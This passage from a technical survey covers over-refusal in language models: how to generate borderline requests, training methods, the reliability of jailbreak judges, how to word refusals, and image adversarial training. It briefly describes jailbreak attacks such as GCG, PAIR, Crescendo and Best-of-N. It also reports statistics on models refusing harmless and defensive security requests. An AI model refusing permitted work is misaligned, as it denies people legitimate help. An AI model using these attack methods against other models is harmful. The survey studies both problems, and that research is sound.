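*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches for the harmless request $x$ that maximises $\log p(r \mid x)$, where $r$ is the event that the model refuses. Counting refusals in a sample of replies is a poor guide at the start, because a model refuses most harmless requests so rarely that the sample would contain no refusals. The counts therefore wouldn't show which request was closer to provoking one.

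They use a lower bound instead. The probability of refusal is an average over possible replies $y$, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). This gives

$$\log p(r \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(r \mid x, y)\big] + H(q)$$

where $q$ is the distribution of replies under the model's sampling settings and $H(q)$ is its entropy, a measure of how varied the replies are. The first term in the brackets measures the model's confidence in its reply, and the second measures how clearly the reply is a refusal.

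The bound favours consistent refusals. Suppose a request draws two equally likely replies, and a classifier puts their probabilities of being refusals at 0.9 and 0.1. The logarithm of the average is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, but the average of the logarithms is −1.20. If each reply had a probability of 0.5, both figures would be −0.69. One clearly helpful reply therefore greatly lowers a request's score.

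In practice, the search samples $K$ replies and computes

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log \hat p(r \mid y_k) + \frac{\lambda}{T_k}\log p(y_k \mid x)\right]$$

where $\hat p$ comes from a small public classifier, $T_k$ is the length of reply $y_k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the model's confidence. Wu and colleagues leave out the entropy because it varies little between requests. With these changes $F$ is no longer strictly a lower bound. Even for the original bound, they caution, a higher value doesn't guarantee a higher probability of refusal.

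Each round of the search has three steps:

1. GPT-4o mutates the current request by adding a misleading context, sensitive words or extreme emotion. It explains why each version is harmless, and a GPT-4o judge discards any that it considers unsafe.
2. The program scores the remaining versions, and GPT-4o recombines pairs of the best ones into new requests. These go through the same safety check.
3. The highest-scoring candidate $x'$ replaces the current request $x$ with probability $\min(1, e^{(F(x') - F(x))/\tau})$.

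A better candidate always replaces the current request. A candidate that scores 0.5 lower replaces it 61% of the time when the temperature $\tau$ is 1, and less than 1% of the time when it is 0.1. The temperature falls over the rounds, so the search can escape a local optimum early on and accepts fewer worse candidates later. One example request in the paper is for a recipe for a dangerous cake that could explode with flavour at a party. Llama-3.1-8B refused it, but answered when the researchers replaced "dangerous" with "bold" and "explode" with "burst".

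The researchers turned 800 harmful instructions into 582 test requests, called EvoRefuse-Test. Llama-3.1-8B, which the search had targeted, refused 65% of them, compared with 13% of XSTest's safe questions. Other models refused them too, at rates of 74% for Claude 3.5, 27% for GPT-4o and only 12% for Mistral 7B. Across nine models, the average refusal rate was 85% higher than on the next-hardest set.

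Three human annotators rated 93% of the test requests safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe. The separate training set has 3,000 requests, each with a helpful answer as the preferred reply and a refusal as the rejected one. If 2% of these requests were also unsafe, about 60 would teach the model to answer something harmful.

### RASS and selection by activations

FalseReject and EvoRefuse have to generate replies to find out whether a model refuses. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* describes RASS, a method that takes less compute because it uses the model's activations for each candidate request instead of generating a reply. RASS needs access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work through an ordinary commercial interface.

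RASS begins like OR-Bench, with harmful seeds and harmless rewrites, but in seven languages. The researchers pick out 120 rewrites per language that several models refuse, and use them as anchors. They then compute a steering vector, the direction that leads from harmful requests to these refused harmless ones:

$$v = \text{mean}\big(g(h_{\text{refused harmless}})\big) - \text{mean}\big(g(h_{\text{harmful}})\big)$$

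Here $h$ is the last layer's activations at the end of the request, and $g$ reduces them to a few dimensions. Each candidate's score is the cosine similarity between $v$ and the candidate's displacement from the harmful requests. The highest-scoring candidates go into the data set.

Selection worked very well for the Llama 2 models. Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the unselected English pool and 61% of the selected requests, and the refusal rates of the two larger models rose from about 6% to 33% and 36%. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went from 5% to 9%. The score may be part of the reason, because it measures only the direction of a request's displacement. A request that is barely on the harmless side of the boundary can get the same score as one that is far over on that side.

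### Separating the activations

X-Boundary and DCR use look-alikes to change how the model represents requests, as well as what it says in reply.

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to defend models against jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several turns. They started from circuit breaking, which trains a model until its activations for harmful answers no longer resemble the original ones. Circuit breaking stopped most of the attacks but caused heavy over-refusal, because the activations for some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones were mixed in with the harmful activations, and the training disrupted them too.

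X-Boundary trains on three losses at once:

- The erase loss comes from circuit breaking. It is the cosine similarity between the activations for a harmful exchange before and after training, so the model lowers it by moving those activations away from where they were.
- The retain loss is the distance that activations move for ordinary exchanges, for look-alikes with helpful answers and for existing refusals. It holds all of these in place.
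- The separation loss is the cosine similarity between the activations for a refusal and those for a look-alike. Most erased harmful activations end up near the refusals, so pushing refusals away from look-alikes keeps the two kinds of request apart.

The erase and separation losses stop at zero once the two sets of activations are at right angles, so training does not push them further apart than necessary.

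The researchers tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-7B, using 500 look-alikes from OR-Bench's large collection. Adding the look-alikes to the retain set cut refusals from 34% to 6% on OR-Bench, but only from 20% to 18% on XSTest. Refusals rose slightly on OKTest, another set of safe questions. Adding the separation loss then cut refusals to 10% on XSTest and from 28% to 17% on OKTest. So the extra data mainly helped with look-alikes similar to those in training, while the separation loss also helped with unfamiliar ones.

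Lu, Xu and colleagues' method, DCR, separates the activations of harmful and harmless requests before refusal training. The first stage uses XSTest's 250 safe questions and 500 harmful requests, without replies. A contrastive loss pulls two requests' activations at a middle layer together if both are harmful or both harmless, and pushes them apart otherwise. It pushes hardest on pairs with the most similar activations. The layers after the middle one stay frozen. The second stage is refusal training, which follows Bianchi and colleagues' recipe with 1,000 safety examples.

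Their argument for the first stage is a bound on the spillover. With the later layers frozen and some assumptions about how smoothly they respond,

$$\|K(x', x)\| \;\le\; c\, h(x')^\top Q\, h(x) + \Delta$$

where $h$ is the activations at the middle layer, $Q$ weights their similarity, $c$ is a constant and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. Making the activations less similar therefore lowers the ceiling on $K$. A lower ceiling doesn't force $K$ itself to fall, so the measurement matters more than the theorem. On 25 requests of each kind, the average $K$ between harmful requests and look-alikes did fall substantially.

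### Over-refusal and robustness after training

All six methods reduce over-refusal compared with similar training that leaves them out. The table shows one model for each method, with over-refusal in the first row and robustness in the second. Lower is better in both rows. EvoRefuse is compared with training on harmful requests alone, the refusal triggers with training on harmful requests plus ordinary instructions, X-Boundary with circuit breaking, DCR with Bianchi and colleagues' recipe, FalseReject with training on a general instruction set, and RASS with training on randomly chosen look-alikes.

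| Method and model | Measure | Before | Comparison training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRefuse, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe XSTest questions refused | 10% | 55% | 7% |
| | JailbreakV attacks not refused | 40% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal triggers, uncensored Llama 3 8B | Harmless requests refused, five sets | 6.5% | 89.6% | 28.5% |
| | Harmful requests not refused, three sets | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
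| X-Boundary, Llama-3-8B | Harmless requests refused, four sets | 9.4% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
| | Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| DCR, Llama-3-8B | Hard OR-Bench requests refused | – | 41% | 15% |
| | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | – | 7% | 9% |
| FalseReject, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard OR-Bench requests refused | – | 46.7% | 22.5% |
| | GCG attacks that succeeded | – | 51.5% | 45.5% |
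| RASS, Llama 2 | Hard OR-Bench requests refused | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| | Attack success | – | – | not reported |

Training with EvoRefuse reduced over-refusal and made the model more robust than it was before training. The model was still less robust than one trained only on harmful requests, failing to refuse 26% of JailbreakV attacks rather than 19%. Most developers would accept that loss of robustness, because the model trained only on harmful requests refused more than half of XSTest's safe questions.

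X-Boundary has the best evidence that over-refusal can be reduced without losing much robustness. It cut average over-refusal by more than half compared with circuit breaking on all four of the main models, which had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, while attack success rose by at most four percentage points. The Crescendo attack adjusts its questions to the model's replies, so it is a harder test than a fixed list of questions. But X-Boundary didn't bring over-refusal below its level before any of this training. On PHTest, a set of machine-written harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama-3-8B refused 14% of requests before training and 29% after.

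FalseReject is the only method in the table that improved both measures relative to its comparison training. The same held for smaller Llama and Gemma models and for three other attacks, although the gains were mostly a few points and many attacks still succeeded. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request, succeeded against the trained Qwen nearly half the time.

FalseReject's headline measure needs careful interpretation because it counts a cautious partial answer as a success for both harmful and harmless requests. A model that gave such an answer to every request would score 100% on both, and the training answers encourage something close to this. On FalseReject's own test, the share of requests that Llama-3-8B refused outright fell from 43% to 1%, but on the hard OR-Bench requests the share fell only from 55% to 35%.

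The training requests in FalseReject are all harmless, but training on them also made some models safer. A Llama-3-8B trained only on reasoning examples handled 17% of one set of harmful requests safely, and adding FalseReject's reasoning examples raised this to 100%. This is probably because FalseReject's answers spell out which readings of a request the model shouldn't help with, so the model is still trained on examples of declining.

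The results for refusal triggers look more dramatic than they should, because the comparison model was probably badly tuned. It refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, even though its training included about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Lu, Xu and colleagues used a similar recipe and saw far fewer refusals. Xue and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which left the maths answers intact. There, the stripped requests cut refusals on one harmless set from 67% to 18%. This is still a useful gain, but the model also became clearly less safe, as its compliance with harmful requests rose from about 3% to 13%.

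DCR's results are good, though its robustness figures come from plainly harmful requests, which are easier to refuse than jailbreaks. On Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of hard OR-Bench requests fell from 66% to 29%, while unsafe replies rose from 5% to 6%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, both rates fell. Putting the same XSTest questions directly into the refusal training helped less on most tests, so the separate stage seems to matter. That stage slightly reduced the models' scores on some knowledge tests.

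RASS shows that a method can find hard requests without doing much to stop a model from refusing them. Training Llama 2 on 2,400 selected examples lowered its refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench requests by less than three percentage points. Without any figures for attacks, this small gain isn't evidence that the model stayed robust to them.

Several of these experiments also show a trade-off between answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, which remains after a developer has chosen a method. When Xue and colleagues replaced the stripped requests with looser rewordings, refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to 55%, while compliance with harmful requests fell from 8% to 3.5%. Lu, Liu and colleagues found that adding more look-alikes lowered over-refusal but sharply raised the success of multi-turn attacks. With EvoRefuse, preference training reduced refusals on XSTest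 further than supervised fine-tuning did, from 7% to 5%, but the share of JailbreakV attacks that the model didn't refuse rose from 26% to 33%.

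## Judging the requests and choosing the response to train on

Before a generated request can become a training example, the developer has to decide whether it is harmful and choose the reply the model should learn to give. Even if the request is labeled correctly, the wording of the reply affects how the model treats other requests.

### Wrong labels near the line

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 requests labelled harmful, and 8% of the labels are wrong because the rewriting removed the harm. If the developer pairs every request with a refusal, the model trains on 800 refusals of harmless requests.

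Those 800 harmless requests can push the model towards refusal more than the 9,200 harmful ones. In the simplified model with only two replies, an example whose reply already has probability $p$ has a gradient of size $1 - p$. If the model already refuses the harmful requests with probability 0.95, they contribute $9{,}200 \times 0.05 = 460$. If it refuses the harmless ones with probability 0.3, they contribute $800 \times 0.7 = 560$. More than half of the initial push towards refusal then comes from wrong labels. Keeping only the requests that the model answers, without checking the answers, has a similar effect, because about 460 harmful requests and 560 harmless ones would remain.

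The error rate for requests near the boundary between safe and harmful can be much higher than 8%. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, a public collection of requests labelled safe or harmful. They then selected 1,275 other requests to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students relabelled these without seeing the original labels, and 27.5% of the labels changed, 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A developer who used the original labels would have trained the model on both kinds of error.

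The students' labels were not fully reliable either. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The students' kappa was 0.55, which is moderate. A classifier trained on their labels did slightly better on outside tests than one trained on the original labels for the same requests, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms) of 0.811 rather than 0.800. The new labels were better on the whole, but the gain is so small that many of the changes may reflect disagreement rather than mistakes in the original.

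### How often judges agree with people

Developers use judges on replies as well as requests, to check whether an attack worked and whether a reply is fit to train on. Most published comparisons of judges with people concern replies.

The simplest judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This overcounts successes because many jailbreaks produce replies that neither refuse nor help. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also tended to make answers worse, even from a model with no refusal training and even on ordinary exam questions.

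Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a language model a rubric. The model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal therefore scores 0. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 2 for specificity and 4 for being convincing scores $(0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5$.

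Souly and colleagues compared several judges with people on 1,361 replies, taking the median of five human ratings as the correct score. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Judge | Average overstatement of harm | Average error, all replies | Average error, replies people scored above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
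| HarmBench, a fine-tuned classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The rubric and HarmBench did well overall, largely because they identified harmless replies correctly. Their errors were more than twice as large on replies that people considered at least partly harmful.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same human labels. JADES did best. It splits the harmful request into smaller questions, scores how well the reply answers each one, and adds up the weighted scores. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of a mixed set of 400 replies, ahead of StrongREJECT at 89.5% and HarmBench at 88.3%. The JADES researchers also built that set, but JADES came first on the other set too.

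The other set had 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. A judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which prompts a language model for one overall verdict, matched the human labels 85.5% of the time. Labelling every attack a failure would have matched them 78% of the time. More than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge flagged as harmful were not harmful.

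Searching for attacks makes this problem worse. *Best-of-N*, an attack that tries up to 10,000 small variations of a request, counts as successful if the judge flags even one reply. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless replies yield about ten false successes. An attacker model trained on the judge's score is also rewarded for finding the judge's mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open models, kept the replies that a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People judged only 1,437 harmful, although they were told to count an attempt to comply as harmful even if its directions wouldn't work. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than guessing. Because one judge had already flagged every reply in this sample,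 the result is weak evidence of the other judges' accuracy on ordinary replies. But a developer gets similar replies from an attack search that keeps whatever the judge flags.

Voting among judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that each err independently 20% of the time produce a wrong majority 10.4% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges made many of the same mistakes. They were nearly unanimous but wrong on some kinds of request, and one judge was right on only 17% of the replies that all the others got wrong.

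A rubric judge can do better than this on borderline cases. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, a person checked 250 of the judge's verdicts, with extra cases drawn from just above and below its threshold. The person and the judge agreed on 80% (kappa 0.594), which still leaves disagreement on a fifth of the kind of case that matters most in near-boundary training.

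### What human review can settle

Since judges are weakest on borderline requests, developers could have people review the requests with middling scores. Human effort is most useful there, but people also disagree most on these cases. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, annotators agreed strongly on safe and harmful items and much less on a middle class called "sensitive".

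*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among annotators. An annotator may misunderstand the task, for instance by rating the whole exchange when the instructions ask only about the reply. The policy may be ambiguous, as when it bans "offensive language" without saying whether such language may be quoted for teaching. Or annotators may understand the policy but hold different views about what is harmful. A majority vote hides which of these causes is present, and each needs a different remedy. Better training of annotators fixes the first and clearer wording fixes the second, but differences in values require a decision about whose view the model should follow.

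Research on hate speech suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators comes from differences in judgement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted largely the same words as their reason, so they had noticed the same evidence but set different thresholds. Classifiers were inaccurate on these posts whether they were trained on majority labels, the full spread of labels or each annotator's labels separately.

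A developer could discard requests on which reviewers disagree. This removes many wrong labels, but also some of the near-boundary examples the developer set out to generate.

### Refusals with and without the refusal sentence

The simplest reply to a request labeled harmful is a stock refusal, and safety data often repeats such refusals. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that safety data had less than a quarter as much variety in its two-word sequences as ordinary instruction data, and linked the repetition to over-refusal.

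Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by changing the replies while keeping the requests the same. They took 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' data, added 1,024 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned four small models that had no earlier instruction training. A larger model rewrote each refusal into several versions. Some kept the refusal sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), some kept only the explanation of why the request is harmful, and some kept both. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of plainly harmful requests:

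| Reply to harmful requests in training | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered | Safe XSTest questions answered | Safe OKTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| Explanation, then refusal sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
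| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation only, in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Explanation only, naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Training on the usual format, a refusal sentence followed by an explanation, produced the most over-refusal. Using 15 variants of the refusal sentence instead of one reduced over-refusal, and removing the sentence reduced it further. The best explanations named the act, for example by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal rather than that "this kind of behaviour" is illegal.

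This is probably another case of lexical overfitting. If the responses to harmful requests in the training data all open the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening whenever it encounters a word such as "kill". An explanation that names the requested act has to vary with the request, so a single word is less useful for predicting it.

Two further experiments support this. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, and the share of safe XSTest questions the model answered fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase is not a refusal, so repeating it must have caused the drop. They also tried adding the refusal sentence only to training replies whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%, while harmless questions about drugs, killing and stealing were unaffected. The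 results for "money" were less clear, because the model answered fewer of those questions whichever word was chosen.

Leaving out the refusal sentence did not weaken the models against jailbreaks. Across four sets of attacks, Llama gave harmful answers 20% of the time after training on explanations alone and 21% after training on explanations with the refusal sentence. Safety on plain requests did fall slightly. The most specific explanations raised Mistral 7B's rate of harmful answers from 1% or less to between 6% and 8%, while the share of safe XSTest questions it answered rose from 49% to 83%. The evidence comes from light training of small models, so developers with larger pipelines would need to check that the effect persists. But rewriting the replies takes little work and requires no new requests.

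### Reasoning from a written policy

An explanation tells the model why one request is harmful. OpenAI went further with its reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they reply, and trained them on the policy itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it a request together with the relevant section of the safety policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies and writes a reply. A judge that also has the policy filters out poor examples.
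3. They delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the reply. The model has to reproduce the relevant rules from memory.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge that has the policy to score the replies.

In ordinary refusal training, the model has to infer the rule from labelled examples. Here the reasoning includes the rule and shows how it applies to the request, which gives the model a way to handle new wordings. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a question about hiding payments from the police and asks for an answer without the decoded text. The model decodes the question, recognises the trick, compares the question with the policy and refuses.

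OpenAI reports that o1, the first model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better and over-refused less than GPT-4o and the competing models OpenAI tested. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the policy. The method also reduces the need for human labels, since a model generates the replies from the policy. The judge still makes errors, and a vague policy will produce inconsistent reasoning.

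*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) offers an open alternative in which the model drafts an answer privately, then checks whether it is safe to give. Because the model checks its draft answer, it can still catch a harmful request that is worded to look innocent. Against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising its request, the untrained model gave safe replies 26% of the time. Fine-tuning on WildJailbreak raised this to 33%, while fine-tuning on drafts and checks raised it to 70%, or 97% with reinforcement learning added. The final models also answered more than 99% of safe XSTest questions. The safety figures rely on Llama Guard 3, one of the judges that did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the true rates may differ.

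### Partial answers

Safe-completion, the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, begins with a supervised stage in which the model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Suppose a full answer to a chemistry question scores 0.2 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness, a bare refusal scores 1.0 and 0.1, and general guidance scores 1.0 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give general guidance.

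Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models otherwise trained alike, using about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same for plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests. Safe replies to malicious requests scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because the model offered safety information or alternatives instead of refusing flatly. Helpfulness on harmless requests rose only slightly, which suggests that the effect on over-refusal was modest.

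Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Safe-completion training did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with crimes, although Yuan and colleagues argue that these failures were probably less severe. Among the production models' unsafe replies to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm.

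This approach makes the label on the request less important. Each request needs only a category, such as illicit behaviour, and the judge scores the reply. The 800 mislabelled requests in the earlier example would no longer be paired with refusals, so the model could earn a high reward by answering them. But the approach depends on judging replies correctly, which may be harder than judging requests. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* agreed less about replies.

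### When reasonable policies differ

Some requests have no single correct label. Both a network's owner and an attacker can use a port scanner, a program that looks for open entry points on a network, and they may ask the same question about how to write one.

Anthropic chose a restrictive policy for its model Claude Fable 5. It classes activities such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) as "high-risk dual use", though it acknowledges that security professionals do them every day. Whether they are legitimate depends on who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. The model can't reliably establish either, so Anthropic expected to block these activities until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users.

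That choice disadvantages defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading models tend to refuse authorised defensive work. Staff at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, add in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) that attackers can use other models. The most permissive model they tested, whose weights anyone can download, gave usable offensive help on 44% of 1,849 misuse requests. They therefore argue that refusing to explain a port scanner protects nobody. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do.

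In Oathout and colleagues' method, graders rate the request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent question look malicious. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Providing a working scanner is a medium-level failure if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

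Users can lie about their purpose, so a policy that relies on stated intent is easy to exploit. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), from the security company Irregular, instead weighs the offensive risk of the requested content against its defensive benefit. Under that policy, an attacker gains little by posing as a security tester, but real testers also can't get more help by identifying themselves.

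The correct label is therefore a function of the request, the policy and whatever the model knows about the user, $T(x, \text{policy}, \text{context})$. This matters when a developer combines data sets built under different policies. If 60% of the examples of one kind of request are refusals and 40% are answers, the average loss is

$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of refusing. It is lowest at $p = 0.6$, so training teaches the model to refuse such requests at random, six times in ten. Neither policy asks for that.

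Putting the context into the training example removes the contradiction. The same question can then be paired with a helpful answer when the system prompt describes a verified security team, and with a partial answer or refusal when it describes the general public. If the context is missing, a data set can keep both labels. *AgentAuditor* (2025), which concerns AI agents, marks ambiguous records and provides strict and lenient versions of its labels, so developers can train on the version that matches their policy.

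## Adversarial training for images and its direct translation to tokens

Generated requests are hard to label. Researchers who study image classifiers have less trouble because they change a picture so slightly that it still shows the same thing and keeps its original label. They developed adversarial training around such pictures, repeatedly searching for the inputs the model handles worst as it changes. The first attempts to do something similar with the tokens of a request failed.

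### How small changes fool a classifier

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". There are 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and a picture of a cat scores 0.6. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens the others. Each change lowers the score by 0.001, so all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the picture is classified as a dog.

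*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. A picture with more pixels is therefore easier to attack, even though no single pixel changes by more than before. The attacker has to choose the changes carefully, because if each pixel moved up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out. In the example, random changes would typically move the score by only about 0.03.

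A neural network doesn't have one weight per pixel, but the gradient of its loss with respect to the picture plays the same part. It shows, for that particular picture, which way to move each pixel to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel in that direction by the full amount allowed:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The attack needs only one gradient calculation.

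Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and their network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training on digits with random noise hardly helped, with error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. They then trained a network by weighting the loss on ordinary and attacked digits equally, computing new attacks as the network changed, and its error on attacked digits was 17.9%. This training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits.

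They believed the attack works because networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear example still helps explain how tiny changes add up, but it doesn't fully explain why networks are vulnerable.

### Minimising the worst case

A single step is a crude attack, and a network that resists it may fail against a better one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began with the property they wanted the network to have:

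$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The perturbation set $S$ contains the changes the adversary may make, usually every change that alters each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. If the loss on a picture is small for every $\delta$ in $S$, no allowed attack on that picture can succeed, which is a much stronger property than resisting a list of known attacks.

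To approximate the inner maximum, they used projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps instead of one large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step has size $\alpha$, and if a step takes a pixel outside its allowed range, $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves it back to the nearest edge of that range. A common setting is ten steps of size 2, with each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, allowed to change by at most 8. A value that starts at its original level and moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. The gradient changes as the image changes, so recomputing it at each step usually finds a more damaging change than following the first gradient throughout.

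This search is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found peaks that were far apart but almost equally high. This suggests that one run finds an attack about as strong as any that a gradient-based method would find, although a much higher peak could still exist.

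Networks trained on these attacks correctly classified more than 89% of attacked MNIST digits. They classified 46% correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. The networks had to be larger than those needed for ordinary classification, because a decision boundary that must stay some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

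### What robustness costs

The linear example also shows why robustness tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 pixels together contribute 0.3 of the cat's score of 0.6. A classifier that ignores those pixels gives the picture a score of 0.3, but the attacker now has only 200 useful pixels to change and can lower the score by at most 0.2, so the picture is still classified as a cat. Some other pictures were classified correctly only because of the ignored pixels, and the classifier now gets those wrong even without an attack.

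*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy by comparing each of 184 robust classifiers with an ordinary network of the same or similar design. Under the usual limits on how far each pixel can change, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 8.5 points less on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when the comparison included only exact matches of design.

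Accuracy under attack has improved slowly. The best established figure for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is 73.71%. The same network classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, while ordinary networks reach 99.5%. For CIFAR-100, the best figure is 42.66%, with 75.22% on unaltered pictures. Another CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28% under the standard set of attacks but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. These figures measure accuracy against the attacks tried so far, and a better attack can lower them.

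The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Ten attack steps made each training step take nine times as much computation. Training used 300 million synthetic pictures and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, a large amount for sorting small pictures into ten classes. From many smaller training runs, the researchers estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations with current methods, and that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation is used.

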